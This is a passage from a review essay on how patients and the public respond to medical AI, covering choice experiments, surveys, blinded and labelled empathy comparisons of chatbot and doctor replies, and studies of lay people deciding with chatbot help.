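Bracic and colleagues conclude that AI performance was the most important factor, but this depends on their starting point of an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would want to advertise. If the AI is already as good as a general practitioner, raising it above specialist level adds 13.4 points (32.5 minus 19.1), less than the 18.4 points for a clinician. On these averages, a clinic whose system matches a general practitioner would attract more patients by putting a clinician in the room than by buying a system that outperforms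 specialists.

The same caution applies to the trade-off experiment by Longoni and colleagues, where the type of provider ranked first. They varied accuracy only from 81% to 87%, whereas Bracic and colleagues varied performance from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist. A feature tends to look more important when researchers vary it more widely, so the two rankings don't really conflict.

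The published effects don't show why respondents wanted the clinician. If they wanted someone to catch the AI's mistakes, the clinician should have mattered less in visits where the AI was better than a specialist. If they valued human contact for its own sake, the clinician should have mattered about as much however well the AI performed. The effects are averages over all the other features, so they can't separate these explanations, although reanalysing the choices probably could. Respondents also learned only that a clinician would be present, so some may have imagined a dermatologist checking the diagnosis and others a sympathetic nurse.

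The results for training data and approval bear on uniqueness neglect and on the problem of judging expert advice. People preferred an AI trained on data that represented the US population. But an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy data was no less popular than one they were told nothing about. Perhaps they assumed the data was skewed unless told otherwise, or perhaps the warning meant little to them.

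Patients gave the local hospital's certification less weight than the FDA's or the Mayo Clinic's, even though only a local check can show whether a system works on that hospital's own patients. They seem to have relied on the certifier's prestige, much as the Susskinds expect people to rely on an "unimpeachable" brand.

All the visits in the experiment involved AI and cost the same, so the results can't show how many people would have chosen a visit without AI or how much they would have paid for a clinician. The experiment also told people how well the systems performed and who had checked them, which clinics seldom tell patients.

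### Giving up the doctor altogether

Patients may prefer a doctor with worse information to a better-informed AI. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) asked 36 patients in Berlin to choose between an AI with significantly better information but no human contact and a doctor with poorer information. The patients took part between May and July 2024, when they came for the consultation in which a doctor explains a hip replacement and its risks before they consent.

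When choosing between a doctor and a better-informed AI, patients preferred the doctor on average, but not by much. Average scores across groups and consultation stages ranged from 0.58 to 2.33, where 1 meant a slight preference for the doctor and 2 a moderate one. Yet when patients were asked whether a human doctor was essential to the consent process, average agreement was between 5.5 and 6.65 out of 7. Patients who call a doctor essential but only slightly prefer one may be answering the consent question without considering what they would give up by choosing a doctor. The question that asks them to weigh this trade-off is the better guide, though its wording, "significantly better", is vague and the answers don't show how much accuracy a patient would give up.

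In the experiment, the first 12 patients put their questions to the doctor. For the next 12, the doctor typed the questions into ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and read the answers aloud. For the last 12, the doctor did the same, but ChatGPT also drew on the hospital's document about the operation. Hearing ChatGPT's answers didn't change patients' preference for a doctor. The last group had the weakest preference, but it was already weaker than the second group's before the consultation, and the researchers had assigned patients to groups in order, not at random.

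The group that spoke only to the doctor asked 20 questions in total, while the two ChatGPT groups asked 39 and 52, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that patients need a doctor in order to open up. Patients may worry about wasting a surgeon's time but not a chatbot's, or they may just have enjoyed trying ChatGPT, since the doctor was there anyway. The doctor's presence was useful because 15 of ChatGPT's 39 unaided answers contained errors, which the doctor corrected before the patient left. When ChatGPT had the hospital's document, 5 of its 52 answers contained errors. Newer models would presumably do better, so the error rates will go out of date sooner than the findings about what patients wanted.

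*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of people with cancer. Nine compared AI alone, a doctor alone and the two together, and most patients preferred the combination. In one of those nine, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening over either alternative. Some patients were willing to trust AI alone, particularly when it was the more accurate option.

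Adding a human to an AI system may not restore all the trust people have in a human alone. In a skin cancer experiment modelled on the 2019 work, Han (2026), in *Psychological Responses to and Acceptance of Medical AI*, gave separate groups of participants a description of screening by a human, an AI or both together. People were less willing to use the AI than the human, while willingness to use the combination did not differ significantly from either. Trust was highest for the human, lower for the combination and lowest for the AI. Longoni and colleagues found no resistance when AI only supported a human, which fits Han's result for willingness but not for trust. Patients may well accept a doctor who uses AI but trust the diagnosis slightly less.

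Speed is one of the main attractions of a system that works without a doctor, but cancer patients have mixed feelings about it. In the studies that Hilbers and colleagues reviewed, patients hoped that AI would reduce waiting times but feared that it would shorten their appointments and leave fewer chances to ask questions. A hospital that used AI to fit more patients into each clinic would do both. Patients could also interpret a fast answer from the software itself as a sign of either competence or carelessness.

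### What patients and the public tell surveys

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of patients, covering 13,806 people at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. The answers were collected between February and November 2023, mostly in radiology departments. Patients were asked who should make a diagnosis if AI and doctors were about equally accurate. Most (72.9%) wanted both to take part and the doctor to have the final say, while 13.6% wanted AI and doctors to have equal authority. Another 6.6% wanted doctors alone, and 4.4% wanted AI alone. Support for AI alone was higher in the Global South (7.7%) than in the Global North (2.6%).

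A more recent American survey seems to have found nearly the opposite. In November 2025, Kirchberger asked 524 adults which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis (*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 2026). Of these, 62.8% chose a doctor using only their own expertise, 26.7% chose a doctor who makes the diagnosis and then uses AI to confirm it, and 7.8% chose an AI whose diagnosis a doctor then reviews.

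These surveys asked different questions of different groups, so they aren't good evidence that patients turned against AI between 2023 and 2025. Busch and colleagues told people to assume equal accuracy. Kirchberger left accuracy open and said the diagnosis was complex, which probably made people think of cases where AI might fail. Kirchberger's respondents came from a commercial panel, and two-thirds were men and only 4% were under 30. The hospital survey wasn't a random sample either, since it included only people who agreed to fill in a form.

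Surveys of the American public from autumn 2026 vary in the same way. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026), a Pew Research Center report based on a nationally representative panel, finds that people are open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis but generally want a human to review its work. Nearly half (47%) expect AI to worsen relations between patients and doctors, and 10% expect it to improve them. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. In a Gallup survey described in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026), over half were comfortable with AI making such decisions as long as a clinician could review and override them.

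Much of the difference may come from wording, since "relied on" suggests a doctor who has stopped thinking, while "review and override" suggests one who is still in charge. More people say yes when a survey makes the doctor's control explicit. Handler and colleagues found that one American in four was comfortable with a doctor using AI, but their headline question did not mention that control.

Clinicians seem to underestimate how open patients are to AI-driven decisions. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians believe their patients are comfortable with such decisions, about 20 percentage points below patients' own openness. But if the clinicians pictured AI deciding with nobody to overrule it, their estimate may even be too high, because few of the hospital patients wanted AI to make the diagnosis alone.

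A doctor who wrongly expects patients to object to AI might avoid mentioning it, which patients would mind. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports another Pew survey in which 72% said it was extremely or very important for their doctor to tell them about any use of AI in their care. Gleeson (2026), in *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, adds that 53% felt they had little or no control over its use.

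Patients are reassured when a clinician oversees an automated system, but that reassurance is justified only if the clinician checks the system's recommendations. Patients seem aware of the risk, since 81% of Kirchberger's respondents were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely on AI without questioning its results. The concern has some basis, as nurses and doctors in the pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw. If a doctor approves nearly everything the software suggests, the oversight patients asked for gives them little of the protection they expected.

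### Hypothetical and real choices

Almost all of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices. The main exception is the study of a free stress diagnosis, in which participants actually decided whether to enrol, but a stress assessment has much lower stakes than a cancer diagnosis. Donner and colleagues studied patients awaiting operations, but every patient saw a doctor regardless of their answers.

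Hypothetical questions could overstate or understate patients' resistance to AI. Survey respondents can choose a doctor without facing the bill or three-month wait that this choice may bring in practice. Many people already put medical questions to chatbots, sometimes because no doctor is available, and their behaviour shows less resistance than their survey answers would suggest. But people also find it easy to accept AI in principle when nothing is wrong with them.

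The hospital survey gives some support to the second worry. Among patients in very good health, 50.4% said they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, compared with 26.0% of those in very poor health. Busch and colleagues suggest that people grow more cautious as AI becomes more likely to affect their own care, and they mention depression and past bad experiences with hospitals as other possible causes. Only about 200 patients were in very poor health, and two-thirds of them were in the Global South, so the comparison needs care even though the researchers allowed for differences between hospitals.

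People's reactions may also depend on the diagnosis, which they don't know when they answer a survey about AI in general. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow AI than a human when the news was good, such as that their symptoms needed no medical care. The effect was stronger among people who were anxious about their health. Han's participants likewise worried more about a missed cancer than about a false alarm, especially when AI was involved.

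This makes sense from the patient's side. Someone told that they may have cancer will go on to see a doctor, who can catch a false alarm, but someone told that they are fine has to accept the risk that the program missed something. Han also found that people were more likely to want a second opinion when AI had taken part in the diagnosis. An automated system saves the most time when it correctly sends healthy people home, but those patients may insist on seeing a doctor anyway.

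## Empathy and the effect of knowing the source

Some patients who prefer a doctor to equally accurate software may be hoping for empathy. Empathy can mean understanding what another person feels, sharing the feeling, or caring enough to do something about it. A GP may understand that a patient dreads a biopsy without feeling any dread, and may feel sorry for the patient without trying to shorten a three-week wait for it.

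A written reply can show understanding, because patients can compare it with what they meant. If a woman asks about the dose of a heart drug and the writer recognises that she is afraid of dying young like her mother, she can tell that the writer understood her. But in a reply, the writer can only claim to share a patient's feelings or to care. Someone who isn't sorry can type "I'm so sorry you're going through this" just as easily as someone who is, and care shows best in actions, such as phoning the hospital to bring a biopsy forward.

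According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Software could meet this definition, so people who say it can't be empathic because it can't feel are applying a stricter standard than medicine usually applies to doctors.

### Comparisons that hide the source

In the best-known comparison, published in 2023, Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on a Reddit forum and asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to answer them too. Clinicians compared the two answers to each question without being told who wrote which. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 comparisons, and rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors'.

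The doctors on the forum were volunteers, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, warn that anonymous replies to strangers probably don't show how doctors write to their own patients. The 4.6% figure comes from Reddit replies, so it is weaker evidence about medicine in general.

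Later studies used other doctors, and most also found that AI replies were rated as more empathetic. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies and pooled the empathy ratings from four of them, which did not include the one by Ayers and colleagues. On average, the AI replies scored about one standard deviation higher than the doctors' (1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60).

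The four studies behind that average had very different results. In a German study by Armbruster and colleagues, patients rated GPT-4's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors' 2.70. In a second study, raters saw no significant difference in empathy between ChatGPT and gastroenterologists who answered questions about bowel disease, and they found ChatGPT less empathetic in excerpts from longer conversations. A third study asked 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis to rate answers on a scale from 10 to 50, and ChatGPT scored only 1.38 points higher than the neurologists. In the fourth, on autism, ChatGPT scored higher for empathy, but raters found the doctors' answers more useful and preferred them more often (46.9% against 34.9%).

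*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, an earlier meta-analysis by Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), found higher empathy ratings for AI in 13 of 15 studies. The average advantage was roughly two points on a ten-point scale. The two reviews share several studies, so they don't independently confirm each other. All but one of the 15 studies used an unvalidated measure, often a single item, and the raters were usually proxies for the patients who had written the questions.

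Chatbots may score higher for empathy partly because their replies are longer. In one study reviewed by Howcroft and colleagues, ChatGPT's full replies to plastic surgery patients scored higher for empathy than clinicians' replies, but its brief replies did not differ significantly from the clinicians'. Doctors with many messages to answer might write more warmly if they had more time, but that is little help to patients whose doctors don't have that time.

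Hiding the source may not keep raters from guessing it. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators who were asked to identify chatbot answers to questions about medicines got 209 out of 210 right. If raters in other studies could recognize chatbot answers as easily, and if people mark down text they think a machine wrote, the blind comparisons may understate how empathetic the AI's words are.

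Studies of newer models still have the problem of who the doctors are. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compares GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians, and the physicians again got worse ratings for empathy. GPT-5 was also rated less empathetic than Gemini, so a newer model isn't necessarily warmer.

Nearly all of this research concerns text, which leaves out tone of voice, facial expression and touch. A doctor who writes curt messages might be kind in person. *Exploring Primary Care Patients’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Mundzic, Bogdanffy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six interview studies. In one, Latinx patients with diabetes stressed that seeing a doctor in person helped them form an emotional connection.

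### The same words under a different label

Blind comparisons measure the words alone, but patients usually have some idea of who wrote them. According to *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), people rate AI's words as more empathic than human ones, but rate any words as less empathic if they think AI wrote them.

Ruben and colleagues measured both effects at once, using replies to 65 of the original Reddit questions. They showed each of 1,454 American adults one reply and said, sometimes falsely, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. Participants imagined being the patient and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the average empathy ratings.

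| Who wrote the reply | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing the words shifted ratings by about one point, compared with about a third of a point for changing the label. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. With truthful labels, participants trusted the chatbot's replies more than the physicians' (3.58 against 3.12). However, the physicians' replies came from the same forum, and better ones would probably have reduced the effect of wording and made the label relatively more important.

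In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) had 2,280 participants across two experiments read the same four exchanges, about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They told one group that the answers came from a doctor, another that they came from AI, and a third that they came from both.

Participants in the first experiment rated the "doctor" answers as more reliable and more empathetic than the "AI" ones, by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations. These effects are small enough that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the "doctor" answers would give the higher rating only about 58% of the time. The label did not affect how easy people found the answers to understand. In the second experiment, with a sample representative of the UK population, people were also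 less willing to follow advice that they thought involved AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

Adding a doctor to the AI label did not help, although this was the accurate label. ChatGPT had drafted the answers, and a doctor had edited and checked them. Longoni and colleagues found no such resistance in the experiment where the human made the decision, whereas the doctor here revised a chatbot's work. Patients may care about whether the doctor or the AI leads, as well as whether a doctor is involved.

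At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. The label made no significant difference to how many did so (19.3% for the doctor, 18.5% for AI and 22.9% for both), so this behaviour showed no sign of the aversion found in the ratings. It was the only behaviour the experiment recorded, and it shows curiosity about the service rather than reliance on its advice.

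*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports that people found advice more credible when they thought it came from a nurse rather than AI, but that the supposed source mattered less than whether the advice seemed intuitive. This is only partly good, because correct medical advice is sometimes counterintuitive.

The label also matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional experiences and received AI replies labelled as human or AI. They rated the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label hardly mattered when a reply focused on understanding the person, but mattered when it expressed shared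 feeling or care. This makes sense if people can check for themselves whether a reply shows understanding but must take shared feeling and care on trust.

### Doctors who say they use AI

The AI label affects how people view both the advice and the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. The advertisements either did not mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctors from 1 to 5.

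| Rating | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to book | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

In the study, doctors who mentioned AI got lower ratings on every measure, even if they used it only for paperwork. The differences were fairly small, but they suggest that patients may penalise doctors for being open about AI, even though most American patients want to know when their doctor uses it. Most American doctors now use AI, so a doctor who doesn't mention it probably uses it too.

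An advertisement, however, is an unusual way to learn about a doctor's software and doesn't show how the doctor uses it. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, gave people in Germany fuller descriptions of four visits to an eye doctor. In the first of two experiments, 489 participants read about a doctor who used no AI, AI that highlighted features in images of the eye, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis. Trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28, 5.37 and 5.00 out of 7, respectively. Highlighting did not reduce trust, but suggesting a diagnosis did, and it also made people worry more about uniqueness neglect. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly.

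Many participants wrote that they feared the AI would sway the doctor, and some suggested that the doctor should reach a view first. The second experiment tested this with 570 participants. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, trust was 0.64 points lower for AI that suggested a diagnosis than for AI that only highlighted features. When the doctor assessed the images before seeing the AI's output, the gap shrank to 0.18 points and was no longer statistically significant. The participants were imagining the visits, and their average age was about 25. But the results suggest that doctors could keep patients' trust by explaining that they had examined the images themselves before consulting the AI.

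If the doctor and the software disagree, the patient may trust the doctor less. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 135 American adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy. They could then get a second opinion from an AI assistant. Participants found the recommendation more credible when the assistant agreed with it. If the assistant disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Disagreement increased uncertainty most among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

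Dr. Alex was itself a chatbot playing a doctor, and the effects appeared only among participants who found it human-like. Becoming less certain also may not have been a mistake, since disagreement between two sources you consider competent is usually a reason to be less sure that either is right. Seeing the doctor as lazy is harder to defend, since a doctor who seeks a second opinion is doing more work.

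The researchers suggest that doctors could explain why the software might be wrong, for example because its data came mostly from white Western patients. This gives patients information they can use. The researchers also suggest saying only that one of the doctor's tools had highlighted points worth exploring, which might protect patients' trust by concealing a disagreement they would want to know about.

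### Choosing or waiting for a human

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) told participants truthfully whether each reply would come from a human or from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and let them choose. Participants imagined events such as a father's sudden death in the first three studies and described their own experiences in the fourth. Across the four studies, they chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, but in every study they rated the AI replies as more empathic and said these replies made them feel more heard.

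The size of AI's advantage depended on who wrote the human replies. In the second study, undergraduate research assistants wrote them, and AI scored 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. The third study used strangers' replies that earlier raters had judged highly empathetic, along with replies by trained crisis responders, and the gap fell to 0.18 points. AI's replies also did not reliably feel more authentic than these better human replies or make people feel more connected to the writer. None of these comparisons matches a patient's choice between ChatGPT and a doctor who knows them well.

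The preference for humans was modest, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. In the first three studies people chose up to 20 times, so some may have occasionally picked AI out of curiosity, and the percentages would then understate the preference for humans. But a similar 58% chose the human in the fourth study, where each person made only six choices and would receive replies to two of their own experiences.

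In another experiment by Rubin and colleagues, 40% of participants were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply rather than hear from a chatbot immediately, according to the magazine Nautilus. The other 60% preferred the chatbot. The Harvard institute adds that some participants chose to wait just to have a human read what they had written, without getting any reply, so the hope of a better-worded response can't explain their choice.

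### Whether empathy needs someone who cares

Some psychologists think these people have understood something about empathy that the ratings don't measure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* sets out the argument. A friend who listens to you for an hour gives up that hour, which is evidence that you matter to them, but a chatbot gives up nothing, so its attention isn't evidence that you matter to it. On this view, the chatbot's words imitate empathy, and they are misleading if they lead people to think that someone cares.

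The findings about labels, choices and waiting support the claim that people care whether a person wrote the words. Wenger and colleagues found that people also felt more heard when they thought the writer had put in more effort, and this link was generally stronger for human writers. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have judged effort by how careful the reply looked, which would make apparent effort easy to fake.

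The argument also fits friends better than doctors, because friends choose to listen and doctors are paid to. When a doctor says "I'm sorry to hear that" at the end of a long clinic, it may be little more than a habit. Whether the doctor follows up the test results is better evidence that they care.

Defenders of AI empathy reply that it should be judged by whether the recipient feels understood and comforted. Software doesn't tire or lose patience, and it is available at any hour. People also feel more sympathy for those close to them than for strangers. The strongest evidence for this side comes from studies where people knew they were reading AI text. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that observers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when the source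 was disclosed. It also describes an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the replies were accurately labeled.

But a response can be rated highly without benefiting the patient. Howcroft and colleagues note that empathic care can reduce patients' pain and distress, but much of that evidence comes from human clinicians. A chatbot's kind words might help just as much if they work by making patients feel understood. But the benefit may instead come from believing that someone is looking after them, in which case it may depend on patients thinking that a human wrote the words. The studies that Richter and colleagues reviewed don't settle this, as none followed patients over time.

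Some doctors already send patients messages that AI has drafted. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, a chatbot's reply under a physician's name received the highest ratings. A doctor who reads the draft, agrees with it and sends it may be expressing real concern in borrowed words, a little like someone who chooses a sympathy card. A doctor who sends it unread falsely reassures the patient that somebody has thought about their problem. Ruben and colleagues think doctors must disclose the AI's part, even though this may make the message seem less empathic.

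These experiments concern health and personal troubles, so they don't show how much clients value empathy in legal advice. A tenant facing eviction might appreciate a kind reply but care more about having someone call the landlord and come to the hearing. If so, comparing written replies would miss most of what a sympathetic lawyer offers.

In both fields, a sympathetic answer can still be wrong. In the German study by Armbruster and colleagues, doctors judged a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, but patients rated those answers highly too. The human experts' answers, however, contained harmful advice more often than ChatGPT's.

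## Lay people who act on chatbot advice about health and law

People without medical or legal training usually can't check the content of an answer, so they judge it by things they can see, such as its length, its fluency and how sure it sounds. These signs are of some use in judging human experts, because people who don't understand a subject tend to find it hard to write about clearly, but they are much less useful with an LLM, which writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Patients who give a high rating to a kind but harmful answer therefore aren't necessarily being careless.

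People who switch from search engines to chatbots may also lose a sign that an answer is uncertain. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online health information as fragmented, inconsistent and hard for lay people to evaluate, whereas a chatbot combines it into one coherent reply. That reply is easier to read, but it may hide disagreement that a person would notice on finding, for example, two websites that differ about a mole.

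### How many people ask chatbots about their health

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results.

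Earlier surveys found slightly fewer users. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) puts use in the past year at 32%, and HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a quarter in a Gallup survey from late 2025. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) cites an earlier Pew figure of 22%. The surveys used different questions, so they don't show how fast use is growing.

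In the Gallup survey, more than half of users turned to AI before or after a doctor's appointment. Using it to decide whether to see a doctor at all, as 15% of adults in the June survey did, is riskier. A doctor may correct a chatbot's wrong explanation of a blood test at the next appointment, but a person wrongly told to stay at home may not see a doctor who could correct the mistake.

Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* describes a poll of 1,007 adults by Ohio State University's medical center, in which 51% had used AI to help them make important health decisions without consulting a professional. That is more than the share of Pew's respondents who used chatbots for health at all. The Ohio State poll may have reached more AI users, or its respondents may have counted tools such as the AI summaries in search results.

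### Telling good medical answers from bad ones

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how well lay people judge medical answers. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Ratings by four physicians put 56% of GPT-3's answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 people each. Every participant read ten questions, each with an answer from a doctor or from one of the two GPT-3 groups.

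In the first experiment, participants guessed the source correctly 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, about the rate expected from guessing at random. Yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the second experiment, participants who didn't know the source imagined being the patient and rated the answers.

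| Rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid and were almost as willing to follow them as the high-accuracy ones. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and the small differences were not statistically significant.

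The AI answers may have seemed more reliable because participants found them easier to understand. Some of the doctors wrote carelessly, and one answer about taping fingers to prevent injury contains several typing errors. Length can't explain these ratings, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

This evidence doesn't fully support the claim that people "over trust" inaccurate advice. An answer was classed as low-accuracy even if three physicians marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it "yes", so some of these answers may have been only doubtful or incomplete. The four physicians also knew they were rating AI answers. Six other physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. Participants only reported what they would do, so the experiment doesn't show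 that anyone would act on the advice.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models would produce fewer inaccurate answers. But lay people may not find the remaining mistakes any easier to spot, because newer models also write better.

### What gets lost between the model and the person

A person's decision depends on more than the quality of a chatbot's answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions with a chatbot's help. They gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

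Three groups used an LLM, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If about a third of chatbot users succeeded, that means a little under half of the control group did. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is worrying for people who use chatbots to decide whether to see a doctor.

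The conversations show that information got lost in both directions.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came partly from people giving the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only partial information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in just seven of those. Real patients might leave out even more, because 26% of the chatbot users in the June Pew survey said they would not be comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed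 around the brain, in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The second loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. One participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions.

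Trusting the models more would not have solved this. A person can defer to a single diagnosis, but if a model lists two or three possibilities, they still have to choose between them and lack the knowledge to do it. Deferring also could not get a patient to 94.9%, because the models reached that figure with a full description written by doctors, while real patients have to describe their condition themselves, often without knowing which details are relevant.

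### Newer models and better questions

Participants in this study used the three models between August and October 2024, and all three are now old. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since phased out the model tested and that its current models are much better at answering health questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether the people using them will do better too.

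They have some reason for doubt. In their study, a model's score on medical exam questions was a poor predictor of how well people would do with it. In several cases, the model scored above 80% but its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore greatly overestimate how helpful it is.

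Some later tests use newer models but still don't involve real patients. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models on 17 medical scenarios, in response to a report that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The evaluation in that report had forced the chatbot to pick one of four options and stopped it from asking questions. Models did better with messages written the way a patient might write them. But researchers wrote those messages, so the test can't show what a frightened person would have left out or how they would have acted on the reply.

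A model could get some of the missing information by asking for it, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers checked the lists against diagnoses that 1,228 participants said they had received from a healthcare provider, and counted a list as correct if its first five entries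 included the diagnosis.

The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. Versions that asked standard medical history questions were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for versions that chose their own questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the same model ran all five versions, the gain came from how it conducted the conversation. The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors couldn't ask their own questions.

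Interviewing therefore seems to reduce the first loss. Breda and colleagues measured whether the right diagnosis was on the list, but not whether people recognised it or sought the right care. The second loss may therefore remain, and a list of five possibilities could make it worse.

### Legal advice with the source hidden

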